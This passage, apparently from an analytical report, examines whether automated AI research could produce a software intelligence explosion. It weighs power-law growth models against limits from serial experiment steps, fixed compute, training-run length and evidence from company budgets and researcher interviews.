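3. The model's other errors do not cancel this one.
4. Automation would raise research input far enough for the maximum to matter.

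If all four are true, a naive forecast is too fast.

Mathematically, the Jones model puts no limit on the pace of progress as research input, R, grows, but R is not simply the number of researchers. A forecaster can limit R by making it depend on something scarce, as Tadepalli does with tasks that only people can do. In his model, if AI can do 90 percent of research tasks, even unlimited AI labour cannot raise research input above about 370 times what the human staff could supply alone, given his estimate of how poorly one task substitutes for another. At 50 percent, the maximum is about six times. This limit rises to infinity as AI takes over the last human tasks. Because he keeps Jones's power law for converting research input into progress, the pace would again have no limit at full automation.

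Trammell argues that there is a maximum pace, using the example of a robot factory. Today's engineers, with today's tools, could not double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them joined the project. They would have to identify an improvement, implement it and test it, probably several times over. Trammell accepts that better tools could raise this maximum. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line, for example, might let the engineers run many tests in parallel. But at any moment, the existing tools determine how much research effort the project can use.

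Trammell uses a calculation to answer a possible defense of the unlimited model, that enough researchers could try every possible AI model at once and keep the best instead of learning from one experiment before starting the next. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) were a single bit, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. With today's technology, storing them would take a structure so large that light would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Unlimited hardware would remove this obstacle, but testing the candidates and comparing the results would still take time.

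Support for a maximum pace also comes from people who take an intelligence explosion seriously. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who wrote Forethought's analysis of whether automation would cause one, also worked on the paper by Chan and colleagues. That paper's supplement accepts that these models break down in the limit, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

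It is much less clear whether other errors cancel out the missing ceiling. Trammell lists several ways automation could speed up research besides adding researchers. AI researchers might become more intelligent, they would presumably not leave to found rival companies, and developers might eventually make them think less alike than people do. Chan and colleagues add that most estimates of r could be too low because they leave out improvements made after a model's initial training. The estimates could also be too high, because computing power grew rapidly during the period they come from, and some of the progress attributed to research may have depended on that growth.

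These errors can't simply offset one another, because they affect different parts of the equation. Errors in r change how strongly the feedback loop accelerates, whereas a ceiling limits the pace directly. Once research reaches the ceiling, a higher r makes no difference unless better software also raises the ceiling. Smarter AI researchers could raise it, for example, if they needed fewer rounds of experiment to reach the same result.

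### Where the error would start

Showing that the model fails with infinitely many researchers, which nobody forecasts, does not prove that it fails with a thousand or a million times today's workforce. Ord has his own doubts about singularities, but he argues that models that contain them can still be useful over a finite range. He is not sure that anyone in the field believes AI will become infinitely capable on some date. Exponential growth describes the early spread of many things well, even though it always runs into a limit later. In physics, a singularity in a model often indicates where the model stops applying.

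This defence can justify most of the forecast in the example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25. Software starts improving at roughly today's pace, and under the equation it improves a thousandfold in 2.6 years and infinitely in 2.9. If the power law holds until the AI workforce has grown a thousandfold, the forecast is right for the first 2.6 years, and the missing ceiling makes only the last three months wrong.

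Chan and colleagues make a still more cautious calculation. They average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three branches of AI, start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, and find that progress becomes ten times faster after about 17 months. Research labour grows roughly 500-fold over that period. A ceiling well above ten times today's pace would hardly affect this result.

The height of the ceiling relative to the predicted pace therefore matters more than how the curve behaves as labour grows without limit. If the true curve saturates like the one in the last column of the table, the power law overstates the pace by a factor of roughly 1 + P/C, where P is the pace it predicts and C is the ceiling. In the standard scenario, with 900 times the labour on the first day, P is about 59 if λ is 0.6. The forecast is then about 6 percent too high if the ceiling is 1,000 times today's pace,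 twice the true pace if the ceiling is 59 times today's, and about eleven times the true pace if it is 6 times today's.

Research input could rise much more than 900-fold. OpenAI alone can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens, or small pieces of text, in a day. In one set of tests, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second and allowing for a tenfold error either way, Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's chips could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers. They assume that an AI capable of expert research would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. For a company with 2,000 human researchers, this would multiply research input by 1,000 to 100,000. With λ at 0.6, a software doubling that used to take a year would then take between six days and nine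 hours.

Some economic forecasts cover an even wider range of research effort. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the Jones equation to the whole economy and assumes that research effort grows fivefold a year for a decade, a total increase of almost ten million times. It finds that productivity would rise about 50-fold, equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. Even the largest increase in research effort in the evidence for the equation is tiny by comparison.

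The model also gives absurd results at much smaller research inputs if λ is higher than 0.6. For their 17-month calculation, Chan and colleagues use an average estimate in which λ is 1.4. At that value, software would double in five minutes if a company had less than 4,000 times its present research input, which is well within the range they consider possible for a single developer. Their forecast avoids this result because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the sudden jump in labour on the day of full automation. Ho and Whitfill themselves regard estimates of λ above 1 as unrealistic. A forecaster who combined those estimates with the jump would get absurd results even with a finite workforce.

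The ceiling on the pace of research is hard to estimate from history. Trammell still thinks automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, and he believes past progress was usually limited by the number of researchers, not by the ways to divide up their work. If he is right, research rarely came close to the ceiling, and the historical record would look much the same whether the ceiling was ten times today's pace or ten thousand times.

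## Steps in AI research that must follow one another

The main reason to expect research to have a maximum pace is that some steps cannot start until others have finished. The serial depth of a job is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. The thirty one-day problems described earlier take thirty days of work in total, but their serial depth is one day if they are independent and thirty days if each depends on the one before.

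Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, use Sudoku to illustrate the difference between parallel and serial work. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently. In a hard one, each blank depends on the others. Many easy puzzles may take as much computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

Liu and colleagues give a formal version of this idea. They call a problem parallel if a network of simple logic gates can solve it with a depth that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the problem's size, and a width that grows no faster than a power of the size itself. Any other problem is inherently serial. One likely example is predicting the positions of many colliding particles, where the outcome of each collision affects the next. The argument relies on something most computer scientists believe,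 that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time are inherently serial.

These results apply only loosely to research. They concern solving a problem exactly in its hardest cases, and Liu and colleagues point out that a parallel method may handle most practical cases or give a good enough approximation. An AI developer rarely needs the best possible design, and finding a useful improvement may take a much shorter chain of steps than finding the best one.

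### Where AI research has to wait

Part of the wait comes from training itself, which adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps, each starting from the parameters the previous step produced. More chips can process more examples within a step, but the steps must still happen in order. Trammell explains that extra computing power lets a company run more experiments at once, whereas shortening each experiment takes a technological advance such as faster chips.

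Researchers also choose experiments based on earlier results. If a model's training becomes unstable beyond a certain size, the next experiment should look for the cause, and nobody can design it properly before seeing the failure. A company with more researchers can investigate several possible causes at once, but only after it has that first result.

Over longer periods, discoveries depend on earlier ones. For example, fine-tuning a language model on people's ratings of its answers is useful only once the model can write answers worth rating. A chain of such discoveries can span many projects and take years, even if each project is short.

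Faster chips shorten training runs, and researchers who think faster need less time between experiments. Neither kind of speed necessarily reduces the number of discoveries that must be made one after another, although a more intelligent researcher might skip some of them.

### Amdahl's law

A formula from computing, Amdahl's law, gives the most that extra workers can speed up a job with a serial part:

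speed-up = 1/(s + (1−s)/N)

N is the number of researchers, and s is the share of the work that must happen in sequence, measured by the time one researcher would take. Suppose a project would take one researcher 100 days, including 20 days of steps that must follow one another, so s is 0.2. With N researchers, the serial steps still take 20 days and the rest takes 80/N days. Ten researchers finish in 28 days. No number of researchers can finish in less than 20, so adding researchers can make the project at most five times as fast.

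| Researchers | Speed-up under Amdahl's law, s = 0.2 | Speed-up in the Jones model, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 16 |
| 900 | 4.98 | 59 |
| Unlimited | 5 | Unlimited |

The two formulas give nearly the same result for up to about ten researchers. In the standard scenario, which has 900 times the labour, the Jones model's figure is about twelve times the other formula's.

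The value of 0.2 is only an illustration. Amdahl's law is also an imperfect guide to research, because it describes a fixed program whose serial share stays the same, while in research s can change as technology improves. If a new simulator allowed 15 of the 20 serial days to run in parallel, s would fall to 0.05 and the maximum speed-up would rise from 5 to 20. But the first AI researchers to take over would have to start with the tools that exist at the time.

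The law also describes a single job, whereas a research field contains many. Even if each project takes at least a month, a company can run a hundred of them in the same month. If each one finds a separate 2 percent improvement and all the improvements work together, software gets about seven times better in that month. With 10,000 such projects, the same calculation gives an absurd improvement factor of more than 10^80. Projects would start finding the same improvements, or ones that do not combine, long before there were that many. A ceiling on the pace of a whole field therefore requires both a minimum time for each round of research and a limit on how much a single round can achieve.

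### Searching a million settings

Extra experiments can replace some rounds of research, but not all. Suppose, for example, that a model's performance depends on a setting with a million possible values, arranged in order. Each test takes a day and shows whether the best value is higher or lower than the one tested. A researcher who runs one test at a time can halve the remaining range every day and needs 20 days, because 2^20 is just over a million.

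Nine tests on the same day split the range into ten parts, and the results show which part contains the best value. Since a million is 10^6, the search takes six days with nine tests a day and two days with 999.

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 | 3.3 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 | 10 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 | 20 |

Each reduction in the number of rounds requires far more tests per round than the last. Going from one test per round to nine is equivalent to a λ of about 0.55, which is close to the value many forecasters assume. Between 9 and 999 tests the equivalent λ is 0.23, and between 999 and 999,999 it is 0.10. After that it is zero, because the search cannot take less than one round. A forecaster who measured λ on the first step and applied it to a million tests per round would predict a nearly 2,000-fold speed-up, but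 the true speed-up is 20-fold.

The search has to happen in sequence only because the researcher uses each result to choose the next test. If the values had no order, the researcher would learn nothing about one value by testing another, and would lose nothing by running a million tests at once. But someone working alone might then need a million days instead of 20. Learning from results means running far fewer tests, but having to wait for each result before starting the next one.

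### Why a company cannot run every experiment at once

A company can't avoid the waiting by testing everything in a single round, even with enough chips to run the million tests in the last row of the table. The model in Trammell's storage example has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, a number with about three trillion digits.

Each version fills more than a terabyte, which takes up over a hundredth of a cubic centimetre with today's technology. Storing every version would therefore require a cube with sides more than 10^(1 trillion) kilometres long.

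Liu and colleagues describe the same trade-off in computation generally, where a shallower network often has to be exponentially wider. Training avoids this problem by moving through the possibilities one step at a time, using each step to guide the next.

The calculation rules out only a blind search through all possible models. A company could still run a million well-chosen experiments at once. Those might replace many rounds of ordinary research, but how many rounds would remain is an empirical question.

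### Faster thinking and the case of SlowCorp

AI researchers could shorten some of the remaining rounds by thinking faster than people. In a ten-day research cycle, for example, a person might spend six days thinking and writing code and four days waiting for an experiment. An AI that thinks 30 times as fast would finish the thinking and coding in under five hours, so the cycle would take 4.2 days and research would go 2.4 times as fast. Infinitely fast thinking would raise that only to 2.5 times.

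Forethought uses a more generous formula to estimate the initial speed-up in the standard scenario. It multiplies the pace of software progress by 2.8 for 30 times as many researchers and by 5.5 for researchers who each think 30 times as fast, for a total of about 15. Thinking speed therefore counts for much more than the number of researchers, but the formula is a power law in both, so neither effect has an upper limit. If AI researchers thought a million times as fast as people, the formula would predict progress a thousand times as fast, even if every experiment still took four days.

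There are also physical limits on how fast a model can think. A language model reasons by writing one token after another, and Liu and colleagues argue that this gives it the serial steps that a single pass through the network lacks. A company can run more AI researchers by using more chips, but making each one think faster requires chips that produce successive tokens more quickly or a model that needs fewer tokens.

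A thought experiment by Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, suggests that faster thinking could be worth a great deal. Since nobody has seen a company with superhumanly fast researchers, they imagine one with very slow researchers and ask how much worse it would do. They compare three companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
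| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to leading AI companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia. NormalCorp represents a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which its AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp's week represents a year in which everyone thinks at about one-fiftieth of normal speed. The number of chips varies so that all three companies can do the same total computation.

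Greenblatt, the post's main author, guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's progress in at most about a tenth of its year. He reasons that if slowing researchers down does that much harm, speeding them up should help by a similar amount. He therefore expects AutomatedCorp to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is about 20 times.

The argument assumes that the speed of human thought isn't special. Greenblatt imagines aliens who think at one-fiftieth the speed of people and have similar computing power. To them, a company of ordinary humans would look much as AutomatedCorp looks to us. They could also argue that the extra speed might be worthless, but they would be wrong if NormalCorp outperforms SlowCorp.

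The post already assumes steep diminishing returns to the number of researchers. NormalCorp has five times as many as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many as NormalCorp, but each increase multiplies research output by about three. In the Jones model, λ is therefore 0.7 for the fivefold increase and 0.3 for the 50-fold increase. If AutomatedCorp's advantages multiply together, removing all benefit from its extra researchers would cut Greenblatt's estimate from 20 times to about six. Most of the gain comes from speed and ability, so much of it would remain even if there were a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

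The estimate is also far below what the Jones model gives when researchers' speed and number count equally. AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times as much research labour as NormalCorp, which at a λ of 0.6 would make progress about 110 times as fast. The difference is partly because AutomatedCorp gets no extra computing power.

Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore the time that computation takes. Taken literally, their thought experiment lets AutomatedCorp spend five of its 50 years on a single training run using 50,000 chips. In reality, this would be possible only if the same run could be done on 2.5 million chips in a tenth of a year. The thought experiment is therefore mainly about sequential thinking, and it assumes that long computations can run in parallel. If each experiment takes a week of real time, NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp can both run at most 52 in sequence in a calendar year.

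One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* argues that ten times as many chips generally can't make a training run ten times as fast, because moving data between them becomes the bottleneck. Someone replied that readers could instead imagine SlowCorp's chips as 50 times faster rather than 50 times more numerous. The commenter answered that SlowCorp's networks, data collection and deliveries would also have to be 50 times faster, and that the intuition about bottlenecks was hard to set aside.

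A more serious objection is that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher but uses methods developed for a very different ratio. It couldn't complete a normal large training run, which takes longer than a week. If the industry had always had slow researchers and abundant chips, it would have automated more of its experiments and designed training to finish in a day. SlowCorp's poor performance may therefore come partly from unsuitable methods, a problem that AutomatedCorp's researchers would have plenty of time to fix. The fair comparison would be with a SlowCorp whose methods had been developed for its own conditions, and the commenter who raises this objection has no intuition about how it would perform. The objection weakens the inference from a tenfold loss to a tenfold gain, though it doesn't show that the gain would be small.

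Other commenters doubt that extra thinking helps that much. One suspects that spending longer designing an experiment has sharply diminishing returns, since researchers develop good judgment mostly by running experiments. Another expects a thousand research groups to have the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thinks a tenfold speed-up is more likely than a twentyfold one. According to a reply, even a pessimistic λ of 0.4 would make AutomatedCorp's additional workers equivalent to a fivefold increase in speed, on top of the 50-fold increase the company gets anyway.

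One commenter proposes modelling AI research as a tree of discoveries, because much of the disagreement comes from different guesses about the tree's shape. Faster workers might barely speed up progress if the tree is deep and narrow, but they can find a way around any slow step if it is wide. Someone replying doubts that such models would teach much beyond what can be learned from studying how far AI research already runs in parallel and what economists have found in other fields. Nobody in the discussion offers a measurement of the tree's depth.

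### Smaller experiments

If waiting for experiments slows research, researchers could run shorter ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that OpenAI accurately predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers might rely on such small runs and skip most of the large ones. They could also check each experiment for bugs before starting it, watch it constantly and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. Work on prompts and the programs around a model needs little or no training of the model.

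An experiment that needs a thousandth of the computation may take much more than a thousandth of the time. Training a small model takes fewer steps and less computation per step, but a small model also cannot keep as many chips busy.

A small test may also give the wrong answer. In the discussion of SlowCorp, one commenter notes that researchers have published many ideas that looked promising in small tests but didn't help, or did harm, in large models. The commenter, who does not work at a leading AI company, guesses that developers typically confirm a new training method at no less than a hundredth of the final scale. Another participant asks whether any number of experiments on models like GPT-2 could have produced tool use or step-by-step reasoning, since such weak models might have shown no sign that these ideas worked.

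Much past progress has carried over to far larger models, however, which would not have happened if small experiments were useless. Developers still use the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, after enormous increases in scale. It seems likely that small experiments can eliminate many bad ideas, while a few large ones remain necessary to confirm the good ones. In that case, research would need fewer sequential steps, but the large experiments, which are the slowest steps, would remain.

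### Shorter training runs

Training a leading model took about three months in early 2025. If each generation of AI has to train the next from scratch, and can make it only somewhat more capable than itself, progress could stall during each training run.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software can also make training faster. Suppose a company's training runs take two months, and its researchers then make training 30 times more efficient. The company could keep the run at two months and use the whole gain to train a more capable model, or cut the run to about 20 days and use the remaining tenfold gain to improve the model. As progress speeds up, models become outdated sooner, so companies would have more reason to choose short runs. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it.

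They argue that training runs could eventually approach zero duration as long as each is somewhat shorter than the last. If every run took 80 percent as long as the one before, starting from two months, an infinite series of runs would fit into ten months. The twentieth would take less than a day. This series has the same form as the finite-time singularity in the Jones model, and a minimum length for a training run would rule that singularity out. If every run took at least a day, for example, a company could train at most 365 generations a year in sequence.

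In the Forethought research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson estimates how much retraining would delay acceleration. His median estimate is that, without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, each cycle consists of improving the software and then training a new model, and both steps must take half as long for the pace to double. The five doublings halve the time needed to improve the software. A sixth doubling lets the company train an equally capable model with half the computation, and so in half the time. Acceleration therefore takes about 20 percent longer.

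Retraining slows acceleration more when progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If the pace would otherwise double each time software doubled, retraining would mean software had to double twice for the pace to double, so acceleration would take twice as long.

Davidson and Houlden added this adjustment to their simulation of a software intelligence explosion, and it barely changed the results:

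| Result of the simulation | Without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of AI progress within one year | 56% | 57% |
| At least 10 years within one year | 17% | 19% |
| At least 3 years within four months | 41% | 41% |
| At least 10 years within four months | 12% | 14% |

Retraining appears to make rapid progress slightly more likely, but differences this small may mean nothing. Elsewhere, Forethought gives the first two figures for the model without retraining as 57 and 18 percent. When progress is slowing down, companies can let training runs get longer again, which makes the slowdown gentler too.

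The simulation accounts for what must be given up to shorten training, but it sets no minimum training time. Every time the pace of progress doubles, training time halves, however short it already is. If training initially takes three months, a 32-fold increase in pace would require training a leading model in under three days. Davidson acknowledges in his research note that the calculation assumes companies can spread training across enough chips, and that retraining could slow progress much more if they cannot.

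In a second calculation in the same note, retraining causes a much longer delay. Davidson assumes that AI research becomes fully automated just after a 100-day training run, when software is already improving about ten times as fast as today. In one version, new algorithms improve the AI researchers immediately. In the other, half the computing power goes to research and half to continually retraining the AI. The table shows how long each version takes to reach a finite-time singularity.

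| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, after a 30-day run | Months with retraining, after a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

If the initial training run lasts 100 days, retraining makes the process more than three times as long. Progress is slow at first because a few more weeks of training add little to a model that has just trained for 100 days.

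The two calculations differ mainly in how automation arrives. The 20 percent estimate assumes that AI takes over research gradually and that companies shorten their training runs along the way. The threefold delay assumes that automation comes suddenly, while training still takes months. Davidson says that the more sudden the change, the more retraining should slow progress. The standard scenario is about as sudden as possible, with 900 times the labour on the first day. Forecasts that start from it should therefore probably allow for the longer delay, unless companies have already shortened their training runs by then or can improve their AI researchers without retraining them.

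## How a shortage of computing power differs from a limit on parallel work

A research team may have to wait for results because it has too few chips, or because it can't plan the next experiment until the current one finishes. For example, a project might have 60 experiments in six rounds of ten, with each round depending on the results of the one before. Each experiment uses 1,000 chips for five days, and extra chips would not make it faster. A team with 1,000 chips has to run the experiments one at a time, which takes 300 days. With 10,000 chips, it can run a whole round at once and finish in 30 days, and adding more chips would not shorten this further.

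Unlimited chips would therefore remove the shortage of computing power as an objection to very fast software progress, but not the limit on parallel work. The project takes 30 days because its rounds of experiments have to run one after another, and after each round the researchers would still have to compare ten results and agree on what to try next. Inside a company the two problems can look the same, because in both cases people wait for experiments and hiring more people doesn't help.

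A company can overcome a compute shortage by buying more compute. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The limit on parallel work rises only when researchers find ways to shorten experiments, run fewer rounds of them or coordinate better.

### Adding compute to the Jones model

In the Jones equation, research input R can itself depend on labour, L, and experimental compute, K. Economists often combine two inputs with the Cobb-Douglas formula:

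R = K^ε L^(1−ε)

Here ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of research input R with respect to compute, so 1 percent more compute raises R by ε percent. Doubling both inputs doubles R.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill use OpenAI's 2024 budget to estimate ε at about two thirds. OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute was 59 percent of the total. A more careful calculation, which counts only research staff but includes their equity and a broader set of research costs, gives about 75 percent. Their estimate is the average of the two figures.

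A budget share can stand in for an elasticity if the company spends its money well. If another dollar of chips brought more progress than another dollar of salaries, the company would shift money towards chips until the two were equal. At that point, because the company spends twice as much on compute as on labour, 1 percent more compute costs twice as much as 1 percent more labour and should bring twice as much progress. Companies may misjudge this, but Cunningham and colleagues note that a company's budget would still reflect what it believes.

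If ε is two thirds and the stock of chips is fixed, research input grows only with the cube root of labour, so the 900-fold increase in labour in the standard scenario raises research input less than tenfold. With λ at 0.6, the pace of progress then rises about 3.9-fold, compared with 59-fold when labour is the only input.

The feedback loop weakens by the same factor of three. Each doubling of software still doubles the number of AI researchers, but this now multiplies the pace by 2^(λ/3) instead of 2^λ. The returns that matter for an explosion become

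(1 − ε)λ/β

or one third of r. In the earlier example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, r falls from 2.4 to 0.8. Each doubling of software used to raise the growth rate by 27 percent, and it now lowers it by about 3 percent, so the singularity disappears. The same correction brings all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r below 1.

The Cobb-Douglas version still puts no ceiling on the speed of software progress, because extra labour always helps, even if the number of chips never changes. But for software to double in five minutes, a company would need an absurd amount of labour, about 10^25 times today's, compared with 230 million times in the model without compute.

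### How fixed compute can create a ceiling

A more flexible formula lets the two inputs replace each other more or less easily:

R = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Economists call this the constant-elasticity-of-substitution form. The weight α (alpha) sets the importance of compute at the starting point, and ρ (rho) sets how well one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. If ρ is below zero, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve.

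Suppose K and L both start at 1, which makes R equal to 1, and the weights are equal. With ρ at −0.2, the formula becomes

R = (0.5 + 0.5 L^(−0.2))^(−5)

As labour grows, L^(−0.2) shrinks towards zero and only the first term remains, so R approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32. Even an unlimited number of researchers using today's chips could not raise research input more than 32-fold.

With compute fixed and equal weights, research input rises as follows:

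| Labour | ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 900 times | 30 | 10 | 4.8 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 5.7 |

The last column uses a value that Epoch AI researchers proposed, taken from Oberfield and Raval's study of American manufacturing. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson reports that economic estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between 2 and 100.

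Davidson treats the formula's result as the pace of progress. If the result is instead the research input in a Jones equation with λ at 0.6, the ceiling on the pace falls from 32 to 8. The weights matter too, although Davidson considers them less important. If compute has a weight of two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill's budget figures suggest, the ceiling on research input falls from 32 to 7.6, and the ceiling on the pace falls from 8 to 3.4.

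Some extended Jones models therefore already have a ceiling. The objection that the model allows unlimited progress applies to the versions that use labour alone or the Cobb-Douglas form. The ceiling in Tadepalli's model comes from scarce human labour instead, and he deliberately leaves out the compute that experiments need.

A ceiling set by scarce chips rises in proportion to the number of chips, so it can't replace a limit on parallel work. If a company had a million times as many researchers and a million times as many chips, research input would rise a millionfold for any value of ρ. With λ at 0.6, software would then double in about two hours, as in the model without compute. This difference may not matter to a forecaster who expects chips to remain scarce, because the lower of the two ceilings sets the pace. If compute limits progress to six times today's pace, it makes little difference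 whether serial work would have limited it to 50 times.

### What AI companies' budgets reveal

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure substitution at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They assembled 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each with estimates of one company's staff, wages, chip costs and computing power in one year.

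The method relies on the rise in wages relative to the price of computation. A company that can easily replace labour with compute should respond by buying much more compute per employee. The size of this response is the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ). Fixed compute creates a ceiling only if σ is below 1, which means that labour and compute are complements rather than substitutes.

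Whitfill and Wu got opposite results depending on how they measured compute. When they used the amount of computation, σ was 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. When they used the number of experiments as large as a leading model's training run, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

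The same spending can support both answers, as a simplified example shows. Suppose computation becomes ten times cheaper and a company responds by buying 100 times as much, while keeping the same staff at the same wages. Its compute bill rises tenfold. Because the company bought far more of the input that became cheaper, compute and staff look like substitutes, with a σ of 2. But suppose that the leading model also takes 100 times as much computation to train. The company can then run only as many full-sized experiments as before, and each costs ten times as much. Measured in experiments, it bought the same amount despite the higher price, which implies a σ of zero.

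The right answer depends on whether research needs experiments near the largest scale, and that can't be determined from the budgets. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the first version, but they point out that adding the size of training runs changed the result, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

Their data on research compute are especially weak. They assume that each company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio that the news site The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs. Both results could be wrong if the true ratio changed over time. If it stayed constant, an error in its value wouldn't matter, because the ratio would drop out of the calculation.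 The second result is more vulnerable, because assuming a constant ratio also means assuming that the number of full-sized experiments never changed, and that number is one of the two inputs the calculation is supposed to compare.

Most of Whitfill and Wu's checks left the pattern intact, including one that used only DeepMind, where the wage data are best. But calculating compute prices differently lowered the first estimate to 0.89. That is slightly on the side of complements, although the margin of error includes 1. A value of exactly 0.89, with equal weights, would cap research input at roughly 300 times today's level.

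If σ is below 1, better software cannot start an explosion by adding researchers. Progress could accelerate on fixed chips only if β were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find. In that case, human researchers alone could have set off the explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible. Both later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

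### What five researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews that tried to answer the same question more directly. The interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies what 900 times the labour would do, using the standard scenario of 30 copies at 30 times human speed. The scenario gave the AI workers their own chips and let the compute for experiments keep growing at its recent rate, so it allowed more compute than a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware would.

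| Researcher | Normal progress and the time it would take | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2; 10 years in 4 or 5; 30 years in 10 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in about 4 months; 10 years in 3 or 4 | 10, then about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1; 10 years in 1 or 2 | 3, then 5 to 10 |

The highest answer is only a third of the 59-fold speed-up from the labour-only model. The answers are compatible with almost all the other results, including the 3.9-fold speed-up from Cobb-Douglas with an ε of two thirds and the tenfold rise in the table for a ρ of −0.2.

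The researchers disagreed most about how far extra thinking could improve the use of the available chips. The first researcher estimated that running experiments at smaller scales would speed up experimental work by 5 percent, while the third estimated tenfold. Estimates of the gain to a whole project from better allocation of people and chips ranged from 5 percent to 100-fold.

Most interviewees named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, which could reflect either a shortage of computing power or a limit on parallel work. One described a backlog of jobs waiting for chips, which more hardware would fix. Another worried that the work would be hard to divide and that the AI workers would mainly create more work for one another, for example by needing their code reviewed. More hardware wouldn't fix those problems. The interviewers' script didn't include a scenario with unlimited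 chips, which would have separated the two limits.

The sample is small and unrepresentative, with only five people, all from the interviewers' own networks. The interviews took place in March 2024, before any of the five could have worked with today's AI agents. Their answers are weak evidence about the size of the jump, but they suggest that people who do this work expect far less from extra labour than a labour-only power law predicts.

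### Improvements that only work at scale

Compute may limit progress in another way if the best ideas look useless in small tests. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025) divides past improvements into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. Josephson and his colleagues reviewed the history of language models since about 2017 and tested several improvements on a small model with 165 million parameters. Three that work at any scale together cut training compute by a factor of 3.5. The transformer cuts training compute by a factor of 10 to 50 in large models but only slightly in small ones.

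Josephson attributes perhaps 99 percent of the total gain to improvements that depend on scale. His post is based on *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), in which his team found that these improvements made no difference to the small model or slightly harmed it. The team didn't train any large models, so the evidence that the improvements help them comes from earlier publications. The team also left out improvements made after initial training, which often need smaller experiments.

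*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by another route. It estimates that two changes could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch to transformers from an older type of network, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save more compute in larger models, so much of what looks like a steady series of discoveries may have come from companies applying a few discoveries to ever larger training runs. On a fixed stock of chips, that source of progress would run out, however many researchers a company had.

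Many useful ideas nevertheless need little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations in the initial training of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimates that researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight H100 chips, or with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2. This is consistent with Josephson, who weighs innovations by how much they save instead of counting them, because the half that need little compute could still provide only a small part of the gain.

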